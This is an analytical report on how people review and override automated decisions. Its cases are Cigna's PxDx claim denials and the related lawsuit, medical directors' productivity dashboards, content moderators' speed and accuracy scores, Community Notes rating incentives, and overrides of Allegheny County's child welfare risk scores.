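According to internal Cigna documents, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A spreadsheet column headed "PxDx" lists a number for each doctor. One medical director had 121,000 cases in January and February, and two others had more than 80,000 and more than 63,000. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that these were all denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

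At 1.2 seconds each, 121,000 denials take about 40 hours, or an hour per working day over the two months. In early 2022, Cigna listed four minutes as the time for some requests that doctors review individually. At that rate, the same denials would take about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work.

The average does not mean that a doctor looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds. According to a former Cigna doctor, signing 50 claims took about ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds per claim. A doctor who signed 99 claims at that speed and spent 100 seconds on one more would average 1.2 seconds. The figure therefore leaves room for spot checks, but it limits how many there could have been. If the average time is m, the share of claims that got at least t seconds cannot exceed

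m / t

At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, at most 2% of the claims could have gotten a minute or more of a doctor's time. Even if the true average were ten times as high, the limit would be 20%.

ProPublica does not explain how Cigna measured the time, so the average may leave out work that doctors did before they reached the signing screen. The published figures also don't show how often a doctor took a claim out of a batch and paid it, or how many denials were wrong. A mismatch may mean that the patient had no medical reason for the test, that the clinic entered the wrong code, or that Cigna's list left out a good reason. Someone would have to examine the records of a sample of patients to find out.

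The reporters found no penalty for overriding PxDx, and if the former employees are right, Cigna hardly needed one. A doctor will override a denial only if she has some reason to think it is wrong, and that reason is usually in a file she hasn't opened. Coordinators at naviHealth knew enough about their patients to disagree with the software, but the 1% target discouraged them from acting on that knowledge. A Cigna doctor signing a batch would rarely have known enough to disagree, so a promise never to punish overrides would have made almost no difference.

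### Cigna's defense of PxDx

In a statement responding to the story, Cigna describes PxDx as a simple process that has sped up payments for common, relatively low-cost services. It covers about 50 tests and procedures, such as vitamin D screening and chemical peels. Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and the denials are less than 1% of all its claims. According to the company, the check takes place after treatment, so it doesn't prevent anyone from getting care. In-network clinics should not bill patients for these denied claims. Clinics can appeal, or resubmit a claim with an updated diagnosis code, which Cigna then pays automatically. Cigna also says that savings go to employers and other clients, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

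If the 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that went through PxDx, Cigna automatically paid about 4.7 million others in the same two months, so most clinics probably did get their money quickly. But Cigna was already paying every claim for the nerve test without review, so adding the test to the list could only increase denials. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing PxDx, made the same objection about the system as a whole: "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't."

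Resubmitting a claim makes sense when the code was wrong, because the clinic knows the patient and can easily correct the mistake. It works less well if the code was right and the list was too narrow. The patient then has to appeal, and Cigna estimated in one corporate document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Former employees said the company knew that many patients would rather pay a few hundred dollars than contest the decision.

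Cigna also says that PxDx involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense, but nothing in the evidence suggests that PxDx uses machine learning. The company adds that it largely modeled PxDx on Medicare's process, which gives a treating doctor no chance to discuss the denial with another doctor. According to ProPublica, Medicare's automatic system rejects claims for improper codes but not on medical grounds.

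### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Suzanne Kisting-Leung had an ultrasound in 2022 because her doctor suspected a risk of ovarian cancer, and Cigna refused to pay the $198 bill. She sued in July 2023, and the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) names five other patients with her. They allege that Cigna promised in its policies that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, but that in practice PxDx decided. They took the 1.2-second figure from ProPublica, so their complaint is not independent evidence for it.

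In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) argued that the claims of three of the six patients, including Kisting-Leung, had never gone through PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three patients, who offered no evidence to the contrary. Drozd also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits, because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

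Drozd let the challenge to the review process itself go ahead. Cigna had argued that it kept its promise because doctors used PxDx and approved the denials. Drozd found that the wording of the plans clearly rules out letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". A California law also reserves denials on medical grounds for licensed health professionals. On that point, he wrote that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. A judge has to treat a plaintiff's factual allegations as true at this stage, so Drozd did not find that the figure is correct. But under his ruling, Cigna can't defeat the case just by pointing to a doctor's signature.

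In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted that it had used PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied the allegation about 1.2 seconds. In the scheduling report, its lawyers called the number inaccurate and said the evidence would show this, but they did not offer another number.

The two remaining named plaintiffs are Samantha Dababneh, who had a vitamin D test, and Randall Rentsch, who had epidural injections for a pinched nerve. A third, Abdulhussein Abbas, left the case by agreement on August 12, 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Dababneh and Rentsch both accuse Cigna of breaching its duty to run their plans according to the plans' terms. Only Dababneh can still sue under California law, because Rentsch missed the deadline.

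By August 24, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Lawyers had also begun deposing Cigna's witnesses, in sessions shared with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar case in Connecticut. The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask for class certification by October 29, 2026, and that briefing on the request end on March 15, 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. If the documents include logs of the signing process, they could show how long doctors spent on each batch and how often they removed a claim.

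### Debby Day and the productivity dashboard

Day worked as a medical director at Cigna from 2005 to 2022. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes work quite unlike PxDx. Many of her cases were requests for approval before treatment, including complex surgery and life-saving drugs, and she could read each patient's file. A nurse, not software, had proposed denying these requests or been unsure what to do. Day's account is evidence about productivity quotas, not about how doctors respond to an algorithm.

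She took longer than many of her colleagues because she checked the nurses' work, and she said she found serious mistakes. In the file of a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, a nurse had entered the mother's name as the patient's. Another nurse recommended denying a neck ultrasound when the injury was to the hip.

Every month, Cigna sent more than 70 of its doctors a spreadsheet in which they could compare their output. It listed a "handle time" for each type of case, which in early 2022 was four minutes for a prior authorization, two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. Each doctor also had a percentage score. Cigna would not tell the reporters how it calculated the score, so they worked out a formula that fit:

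score = (n₁t₁ + n₂t₂ + …) / H

Here n is the number of cases of each type the doctor completed in the month, t is the handle time for that type, and H is the time the doctor worked. The formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the rest.

Cigna said that the formula may be inaccurate, and that the score compared the time doctors spent on medical judgment with the time they spent on other work, such as meetings. The formula could also fit that description if the handle times are averages, because multiplying them by the number of cases would then estimate the time spent on cases. But a doctor who takes twice the average time per case would get credit for only half of that work, as if she had spent the other half in meetings.

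In October 2020, managers put Day on a performance improvement plan. She had to raise her score to at least 70%, slightly below the median, or she could lose her job. With a four-minute handle time, that target allows an average of 5.7 minutes per case if the doctor does nothing else. A case that takes half an hour earns only four minutes of credit, and she would need seven two-minute cases to get back above 70%. The score doesn't depend on whether her decisions are right. Day said she and others asked how often medical directors' decisions were overturned on appeal, and nobody would tell them.

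The evidence for Day's account is stronger on some points than on others, and Cigna disputes much of it.

| Part of the account | Evidence | Cigna's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna used the dashboard to judge doctors' speed | Spreadsheets from January and February 2022; a written evaluation that calls it the "productivity dashboard" | It mainly helped with staffing, though managers might use it to discuss an unusual result; the reporters' copy is inaccurate |
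| Handle times were the most a doctor should spend | Day and other former staff | They were the average times doctors took |
| Output affected pay | A 2019 email in which Day's boss named transaction volume as a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards | Pay does not depend on denials or handle time |
| Doctors pasted in the nurse's wording and moved on, which staff called "click and close" | Day and one other former medical director | The company did not know the term and would not tolerate the practice |
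| Day could be dismissed over her score | Day's account of the plan; a message from human resources and a recorded call confirm the pressure to raise the score | The plan was meant to help her meet basic standards, and an internal review found no wrongdoing |

The reply about pay does not fully answer the email. Day's boss had mentioned transaction volume, which was the dashboard metric. He had not mentioned denials or handle time, but handle times are part of that metric if the reporters' formula is right. Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee. Two other former medical directors, whom the reporters found without her help, also said the dashboard signaled to doctors that they should value speed.

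Cigna never carried out the threat. Day refused to change how she worked, took months of leave in 2021 for depression, and retired in the late spring of 2022. In January 2022, about a third of her peers scored lower than she did.

The two sides also disagree about whether the pressure for speed led to more denials. Cigna says a doctor in a hurry could approve everything, while a denial may require a closer review, a letter and a phone call to the treating doctor. Day and another former medical director said that denying was quicker because the nurse had already written the justification. Neither side has given separate times for approvals and denials. Like content moderators' quotas, the score would reward whichever answer took less time. A doctor who suspected a mistake in the nurse's work would have to spend extra minutes finding it. Cigna told the reporters that the dashboard had caused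 "inadvertent confusion" and that it was reassessing its use.

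## Content moderation: speed targets and accuracy scores

Social media companies pay people, mostly through contractors, to decide whether posts break their rules. Software selects many of the posts, and an auditor later checks a sample of each moderator's decisions. Moderators often have both a productivity quota and an accuracy score, whereas Cigna's dashboard measured output but not mistakes. The accuracy score measures how often a moderator agrees with the auditor, so if the auditor relies on the software, the score partly measures agreement with the software. Moderators in several countries have described pressure to work fast, but there is little evidence that employers penalize them specifically for overriding the software.

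### From flag to score

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, outlines a process in which automated systems check each upload against a database before anyone looks at it. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report for New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the later steps as they worked at Facebook at the time. AI systems and users together flagged more than three million items a day. Of the content Facebook acted on in the first quarter of 2020, software found 88.8% of the hate speech but only 15.6% of the bullying before any user reported it. About 15,000 moderators reviewed content, most of whom worked for contractors such as Accenture, Cognizant and the Irish firm CPL.

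A moderator worked through a queue of flagged items, choosing "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing" (which put a warning over the post) and a reason from a long menu. A flag is a weak recommendation, because it may mean only that somebody should look at the item. A highlighted word or a pre-filled label is a stronger recommendation, and a moderator who rejects one is clearly overriding the software.

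The auditor then reviewed some of her decisions. Facebook generally set its moderation sites a goal of 98% accuracy, and managers also judged moderators on their individual scores. A correct decision counted as an error if the moderator gave the wrong reason.

### Nineteen seconds per item

*To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) studies how content moderators in India make decisions, using in-depth interviews with 16 of them. Tania Chatterjee, the doctoral student who led the study, also watched moderators work by screen-share. The moderators routinely had around 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, according to *Judgement call* (2025), the University of Queensland's summary of the research. That leaves about 19 seconds per item if a moderator takes no breaks.

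Former moderators in Dublin gave Barrett their own workloads at CPL between 2016 and 2018, which allow a comparison.

| Work | Items per shift | Seconds per item, no breaks | Seconds per item, one hour of breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-language queue, in Facebook's building | 60–80 | 360–480 | 315–420 |
| Same moderator, after a move to CPL's building | 350 | 82 | 72 |
| Pornography queue | 600–800 | 36–48 | 32–42 |
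| Same moderator, when the queue backed up | 1,000 | 29 | 25 |
| Moderators in the India study | 1,500 | 19 | 17 |

Facebook told Barrett that its contractors encouraged reviewers to take as long as they needed and did not enforce quotas. Christopher Gray, who worked on the pornography queue, said team leaders set daily "game plans" with an average time of 30 to 60 seconds per item.

The moderators in India tended to choose items they could judge quickly. In *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas describe a 28-year-old audio moderator whose tool needed two steps to remove a post or end a live stream but four to make a post less visible. She skipped the items that needed four steps, so impersonations and similar content often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. On some platforms, moderators were more likely to remove a post than to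 reduce its visibility. If each extra step takes two seconds, the two extra steps take up about a fifth of the 19 seconds.

Valera Zaicev, who had the Russian-language queue, said moderators under this kind of pressure usually make the opposite mistake and leave up material that perhaps should come down. A quota therefore favors whichever decision a moderator's tool makes quickest, whether that is removing material or leaving it up. A platform could change that by giving every decision the same number of steps, as Chatterjee and her coauthors recommend. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common these shortcuts are, or how the same people would have decided with more time.

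### What the accuracy score measures

The moderators in India also had to be at least 95% accurate. But often no one can look up whether a joke is an insult, so in practice a decision counts as accurate if the auditor would have made the same one.

Suppose a moderator can only keep or remove a post. She is right with probability p, the auditor is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so her expected score is

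pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A moderator who never makes a mistake gets a score equal to the auditor's accuracy. If the auditor is right 95% of the time, the moderator scores 95% and misses Facebook's 98% goal. Gray and another Dublin moderator, Sean Burke, said they were told they had lost their jobs because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s.

Chance also affects accuracy scores. Suppose a moderator agrees with her auditor 98% of the time in the long run, and the auditor checks a hypothetical sample of 50 of her decisions. There is a 26% chance that he marks at least two errors, which gives her a score of 96% or lower for that period.

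Gray's account of one item shows how subjective an error could be. The image showed a baby with closed eyes and limp arms, and an adult's foot pressing on its chest. Gray took it for a violent death and deleted it. The auditor thought there was too little evidence that the baby was dead. After a long argument, he marked Gray's decision as incorrect, and the image went back up.

Moderators could dispute an error, which they called "getting your points back". Clifford Jeudy, who worked for Cognizant in Tampa, estimated that he got about two-thirds of his errors overturned. At that rate, an initial score of 94% would rise to 98%. Meeting the accuracy goal could depend on how persistently a moderator argued, which took time away from the queue. A former colleague of Jeudy's said the disputes in Tampa led to loud confrontations and occasionally a fist fight.

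These accounts come from former moderators, some of whom, including Gray, were suing Facebook and its contractors. Facebook refused to let Barrett visit a site or talk to current staff. Its vice president for outsourced operations told Barrett that the sites typically ran smoothly and that moderators he met on visits said they were proud of their work. Cognizant announced in 2019 that it was leaving the content moderation business, and Barrett's report is now more than six years old.

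Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that moderators made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases. If the audits had measured the same thing, a moderator who scored in the mid-90s would have been better than average. One possible explanation for the gap is that auditors made many of the same mistakes as moderators, which an audit can't detect.

### When agreeing with the auditor means agreeing with the machine

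An auditor who follows the software will mark a moderator down for correctly overriding it. Suppose the software is wrong in a share w of cases, and the auditor accepts a share b of those wrong recommendations but is otherwise always right. A moderator who catches every mistake gets an accuracy score of 1 − wb, while one who accepts every recommendation gets 1 − w(1 − b).

Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of cases. One moderator carefully corrects every mistake, and another accepts every decision the software makes. If the auditor misses half of the software's mistakes, both moderators score 95%. If the auditor misses 70%, the careful moderator scores 93% and the one who accepts everything scores 97%. The moderator who accepts everything also finishes her queue sooner.

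Auditors could come to follow the software if they see the same hints or filled-in labels that the moderator saw. If a company used the same software for the audit, b would be 1 and every correct override would count as an error. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes audits by peers or a dedicated quality team and does not mention software that grades moderators.

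Moderators can use an algorithm's hints without deferring to them. *A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a test with moderators at Google. One version of the tool marked suspected violations on the video's timeline, and moderators could accept or reject each suggestion. The researchers had tuned the software so that at least 40% of its suggestions would be right. Moderators accepted 35% of them, and 56% of the violations they submitted did not overlap with any suggestion. Their decisions also came closer to those of expert auditors, who looked beyond the hints.

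The researchers saw little evidence of automation bias. The similarity between 35% and 40% is encouraging, although it doesn't prove that moderators accepted the right suggestions. Deodhar and her colleagues say Google's expert auditors made better decisions partly because they had no fixed productivity targets. But Google had also picked the auditors for their experience and track record, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

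A moderator in India had much less freedom. Her software highlighted suspect words in yellow, and her instructions were to "ensure that none of the highlighted yellow words remained on the profile". Chatterjee and her coauthors watched her delete the words without considering their context. They found that moderators under tight deadlines often followed such cues mechanically.

This instruction comes closer to a ban on overrides than anything else in these accounts, but the researchers' article does not mention any employer disciplining someone for leaving a highlighted word in place. The researchers quote a message telling freelancers that they could leave if they didn't complete their targets, but that threat was about output. Gray and Burke said they lost their jobs for disagreeing with human auditors. A moderator may well expect trouble for overriding the software, but that is an inference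 from how employers score her work, and nobody has documented it as directly as naviHealth's 1% target.

### What happened when Community Notes scored agreement

The best measurements of how people respond to such scores come from volunteers on X, formerly Twitter. In its Community Notes program, users write notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes to display. In September 2022 the platform introduced a score called Rating Impact, which rises when a user's ratings match the final outcome and falls when they don't. New users need a minimum score before they can write notes.

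Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, used the platform's public data to study ratings from June 2022 to May 2023, with October 1 as the dividing line. The platform's algorithm models the rating that user u gives note n as

r = μ + hᵤ + iₙ + fᵤgₙ

where μ is a constant, hᵤ is the user's general generosity and iₙ is how helpful the note seems to people of all viewpoints. The numbers fᵤ and gₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is high when the two match. The platform displays a note if iₙ is at least 0.4. Most users fall on one side of the scale, so the researchers could track what happened to the minority on the other side.

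| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Average distance of minority raters from the center of the scale | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Correlation between ratings and matching viewpoints, for 1,202 users active in both periods | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Controversial topics: share of posts whose first note was eventually rated helpful | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Other topics: the same share | 6.2% | 19.9% |
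| Error when the algorithm predicts the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

Minority raters moved toward the majority, and some joined it. The share of their ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other users. In the first 12 weeks, the chance that a post got a helpful note rose about 9 percentage points more on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. A rater who wants to match the outcome has good reason to stick to topics on which nearly everyone agrees.

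It is hard to attribute all of this to the score, because the platform relaxed its definition of "helpful" at around the same time and Elon Musk bought the company that October. The researchers call their comparison of topics descriptive. The fall in correlation could be an improvement, if users had stopped favoring notes from their own side and begun to judge quality. But the algorithm's error rose by 76%, and such a change shouldn't have made ratings much harder to predict, because the algorithm has a term for quality. Simple conformity doesn't obviously explain the rise either. The stronger evidence for the score's effect is that users who had joined before the change shifted more than those who joined just after it.

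The researchers explain the drift with a model in which a rater weighs her own opinion, r*, against the outcome she expects, m. Her best rating is

a = ρr* + (1 − ρ)m

where ρ is the weight she gives to her own opinion. If she privately rates a note at 0.9, expects the outcome to be 0.3 and weighs the two equally, she reports 0.6. The model assumes that ρ falls as a topic becomes more controversial. When everyone reports honestly (ρ = 1), the algorithm recovers the true helpfulness of each note, given enough users and notes. When people shade their ratings toward the expected outcome, it gets biased estimates, especially on controversial notes.

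Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are instead of how often they agree. The algorithm first fits the model above and calculates the gap between each of a user's ratings and the model's prediction. It then averages the squares of these gaps to get σ², and fits the model again with each user weighted by 1/σ². Someone who always disagrees with the majority in the same way keeps her influence, because the model predicts her disagreement. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method lowered the average prediction error by 5.7% and the median error by 28%.

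The test used past data, so it can't show whether raters would become more candid. The method may also suit a crowd better than a workplace. If a moderator recognizes a local slur that her colleagues have missed, no model of her past behavior would predict her decision, so the method would treat it as noise and lower her weight.

### The case for scoring moderators

Without audits, the treatment of a post would depend heavily on who reviewed it. One user might lose an account over a joke that another posts freely. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 practitioners from technology companies and civil society, who agreed that good moderation needs consistency and attention to context, among other qualities. These two often conflict. A hand gesture that signals approval in some countries is offensive in Brazil (HIIG, *Inside content moderation*, 2025), and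 both people and machines misread such cases.

Detailed rules are meant to reduce this variation. Facebook's head of content policy told Barrett that she wanted to give moderators as little discretion as possible so that the company could apply its policies to billions of posts a day. Somebody then has to check that moderators follow the rules, but Deodhar and her colleagues note that two people who watch different parts of the same long video may reach different decisions. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that many moderators at a site in Austin paid as little attention as they could and listened to music or streamed movies while they worked.

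Audits can also reveal problems that no individual moderator would notice, such as TSPA's example of an office where everyone makes the same mistake because a training update never properly reached them. Companies can also test moderators on cases they have already decided, a form of the seeded test case. TSPA adds that inspection alone can't fix quality, and that lasting improvement takes better training, tools and processes. Most of these benefits come from re-checking and correcting decisions. They don't require an employer to dismiss a moderator for scoring 95%, although an employer does need some way to deal with one who watches movies during work.

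### The work that remains for people

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside contractors for moderation over the next few years. It had begun testing tools built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, AI was handling half of Meta's content review, and the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). These figures refer to tasks, not to staff as the headline suggests.

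TikTok has also cut moderators as it moves to what *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) calls AI-first moderation, and dismissed workers are contesting the cuts. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Dan Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs at TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain have affected hundreds of people, although the companies are also moving some of the work elsewhere.

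Meta and some of its employees disagree about whether moderation has improved. Employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that some "skeleton teams" had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and that the AI systems wrongly removed posts because they missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports both positions in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Both could be true, because average accuracy across all posts can improve while decisions in smaller languages get worse. Meta's 13% figure also depends on who decided what counted as a mistake.

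People at Meta will still handle appeals over accounts and reports to law enforcement, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*. HIIG cites research finding that the cases left to moderators are often the most complex and distressing.

Harder cases would lower accuracy scores even if moderators were as good as before. Suppose that 80% of items are easy and 20% are hard, and that auditors agree with moderators on 99% of the easy items and 85% of the hard ones. The overall score is 96.2%. If software takes over 90% of the easy items, the moderators' score on the remaining items falls to 89%. An employer that kept a 95% target would then dismiss competent people or teach them to guess the auditor's decision.

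Moderators who handle appeals review the software's decisions, and they override it each time they side with the user. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, GIZ, finds that moderators still work under volume and accuracy requirements, with little tolerance for mistakes. If those requirements extend to appeals, a moderator who expects an auditor to back the software has a reason to reject the appeal, even when she thinks the user is right.

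## Allegheny County: overriding a child welfare risk score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used an algorithm since August 2016 to help its staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, and the highest scores make an investigation the default. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff overrode that default 39% of the time. Some workers nonetheless told researchers they felt pressure to go along with the score. The county has published far more about its tool than naviHealth or Cigna has about theirs. A software fault that displayed wrong scores also gave researchers a rare chance to see whether staff would correct them.

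### From phone call to decision

A call screener at the county's hotline takes down the allegation, looks up the family's records and asks the software for a score. She then recommends screening the report in, which means sending a caseworker to investigate, or screening it out. Her supervisor decides. State law requires an investigation of every report of child abuse, so the score matters only for the other reports, about four-fifths of the total, which concern problems such as neglect, truancy and parents' drug use. The caseworker who investigates does not see the score.

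According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the tool uses more than 100 facts about the people named in a report, drawn from county records such as earlier child welfare cases and jail bookings. The first version predicted how likely a judge was to place each child outside the home within two years if the county investigated, and how likely somebody was to report the child again if it did not. The second version, introduced in November 2018, kept only the placement prediction. Repeat reports had turned out to be a weaker sign of serious abuse, and Black families are most overrepresented at the reporting stage.

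The software sorts the predicted probabilities into 20 bands of equal size. If sᵢ is the band for child i, the score for the whole report is

S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

A report gets the highest score of any child it covers, so a report about two children who score 12 and 16 gets a 16. Other things being equal, a large family is therefore more likely to get a high score than a small one.

The predictions are useful but far from certain. In 76% of pairs of one child whom a judge later removed from home and one who stayed, the second version gives the removed child the higher risk score.

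The county wanted the tool because staff struggled to make sense of the many records they could already see. Researchers found that, under the old practice, staff had screened out one in four of the highest-risk children, whom the model would have flagged for investigation. Nine in ten of those screened out were reported again within two years, and half of those screened in went into foster care. Staff had also screened in 48% of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1% of those led to a placement.

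### The defaults and how often staff overrode them

The first version labeled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if any child's placement score was 18 or higher, though a supervisor could still screen it out. The second version replaced the label with a high-risk protocol and added a low-risk one. According to an April 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the high-risk protocol applies to scores of 18 to 20 if at least one child in the household is under 16. The low-risk protocol applies to scores of 1 to 12 if every child is at least seven. In these cases the screener sees the name of the protocol instead of the score, and the software defaults to an investigation for high-risk reports and to no investigation for low-risk ones. For all other reports, the screener sees the score and there is no default.

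Only a supervisor can override a default, and screening out a high-risk report requires a written justification. The county called the defaults "nudges" and said it chose them because it was concerned that the score would otherwise have too much power.

The written justification is an override penalty, but the supervisor's sign-off is a weaker deterrent than it seems. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the sign-off as a burden of overriding, but the county says supervisors decide every report, including those without a default. So a screener who disagrees with the software has to persuade someone who would have looked at the case anyway.

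The table shows how often staff followed the defaults in three periods. The first row comes from De-Arteaga and her coauthors, and the second from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The remaining rows come from *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), the second of two evaluations that the county commissioned from Stanford University.

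| Period | Default | Followed | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to December 2017 | Investigate | 66% | 34% |
| December 2016 to November 2018 | Investigate | 61% | 39% |
| October 2019 to October 2020 | Investigate | 82% | 18% |
| October 2019 to October 2020 | Don't investigate | 81% | 19% |

Overrides of the high-risk default seem to have halved under the second version, but the rules had also changed. The new protocol excluded households in which every child was 16 or older, and the county had named older children as a main reason for overrides. From July 2019, staff also had to screen in nearly all reports about families that already had an open case, and the later figures include those reports. After adjusting for open cases and other differences, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimated that staff screened in 77% of high-risk children in the later period, compared with 56%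 of similar children before the county had any tool.

De-Arteaga and her coauthors applied the same model to reports from shortly before and after the tool's launch. Among reports that would have received the mandatory label if the data had been correct, the share that staff screened in rose from 58% to 71%. This comparison is fairer than setting the 39% beside the one in four whom staff screened out under the old practice, which would wrongly suggest that the tool made staff less willing to investigate. The designers built the model on reports from 2010 to 2014, before a change in state law at the start of 2015 greatly increased the number of reports.

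Many overrides probably reflected a disagreement about what the decision was for. The model predicts whether a judge will remove a child from the home within two years, based largely on the family's history, while a screener considers a specific allegation. The county says that for many high-scoring teenagers, the allegation did not feel like abuse or neglect. The county still thought these children needed help. Children with the top score had hospital visits for self-inflicted injury or suicide at about 21 times the rate of children with the lowest score. But the county also wondered whether it could help these teenagers outside the child protection system, so a supervisor may have been right not to send an investigator even if the score reflected the risk accurately.

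### Whether staff were afraid to "defy the score"

The county's list of frequently asked questions includes "Will caseworkers be afraid to 'defy the score?'" The county answers that supervisors make all the decisions, consider everything the screener tells them and have full discretion. It points out that in the tool's first full year, staff investigated just 63% of the reports with a mandatory label and about 30% of those with the lowest scores.

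These numbers are good evidence that supervisors could override the tool, but weaker evidence about screeners, who only recommend decisions. Screeners had mainly gathered information for the supervisor before the tool arrived, but now they had to recommend a decision as well.

Elsewhere in the same document, the county treats the overrides as a shortcoming. It reports that the defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model" and says it was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. An employee who read both answers would learn that the county allowed staff to disagree with the model but wanted them to do so less often.

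Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed screeners and observed them extensively for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). According to the county's summary of the study, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool's recommendations, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also felt the county discounted their feedback about the tool. As the employer, the county had little reason to exaggerate these complaints, but its summary leaves out how many screeners made them and what they thought would happen if they disagreed.

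The county documents and reviews overrides, and its child welfare leaders receive monthly reports on the tool's performance. A screener who knows this might hesitate to override the tool even if nobody has ever criticized her for it. The county's published accounts describe no adherence target like naviHealth's and no discipline for overriding. The evidence supports the milder conclusion that overriding took more effort and that some workers felt expected to agree with the tool.

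The interviews are compatible with the high override rate. Supervisors may override 39% of the mandatory labels and still let others stand because writing a justification isn't worth the effort. The 39% figure also comes from the first version of the tool, and overrides of the high-risk default had become rarer by the time the interview study appeared in 2022.

Kawakami and her coauthors found that screeners also had trouble arguing with the score because they didn't know which facts the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different data to see what would change. To decide whether to trust a score, screeners used details of the allegation to work out what might be causing the family's problems. In surveys during the tool's first months, half of the screeners said they were confident that it could assess risk. Screeners' main complaint was that it could not take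 into account recent improvements, for example in a family that was already getting help.

Allegheny screeners had more time than reviewers at Cigna. They typically spent 30 to 60 minutes on a report, while the listed handle time for some Cigna reviews was four minutes. In late 2017, however, staff shortages and a surge in calls led screeners to sort reports into three piles by apparent seriousness before looking up the records or generating a score. Some reports in the least serious pile turned out a week or two later to have high scores. Frontline managers did not report the problem, and the county says it was lucky to notice. The county then brought in extra support and began to monitor how long reports waited.

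### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

For about two and a half years after launch, the software miscalculated some of the facts it fed into the model, often entering a zero where a family had a record. The county fixed the fault in February 2019. Most scores were correct or close to it, but some were far off, and the screeners did not know. They could still see the correct facts in the county's database.

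De-Arteaga and her coauthors used the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated each score from the correct data and compared this assessed score with the one the screener had seen. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those on which staff had no choice. If staff had followed the displayed score blindly, reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether the score was right or wrong.

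Staff did not simply follow the erroneous scores. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, compared with about 30% of the rest. When correct data would have given a report a mandatory label, staff were about equally likely to screen it in whatever score they saw, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. The investigations suggest that staff had good reasons. Among the reports in the 11 to 15 range that they screened in, more than half of the underestimated ones led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

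Errors in the other direction were harder to catch. Staff overrode the mandatory label on 34% of all reports that carried it, and on only 43% of those that carried it by mistake. They screened in the other 57% of mistaken reports for investigation, although some of those families may have needed one for other reasons.

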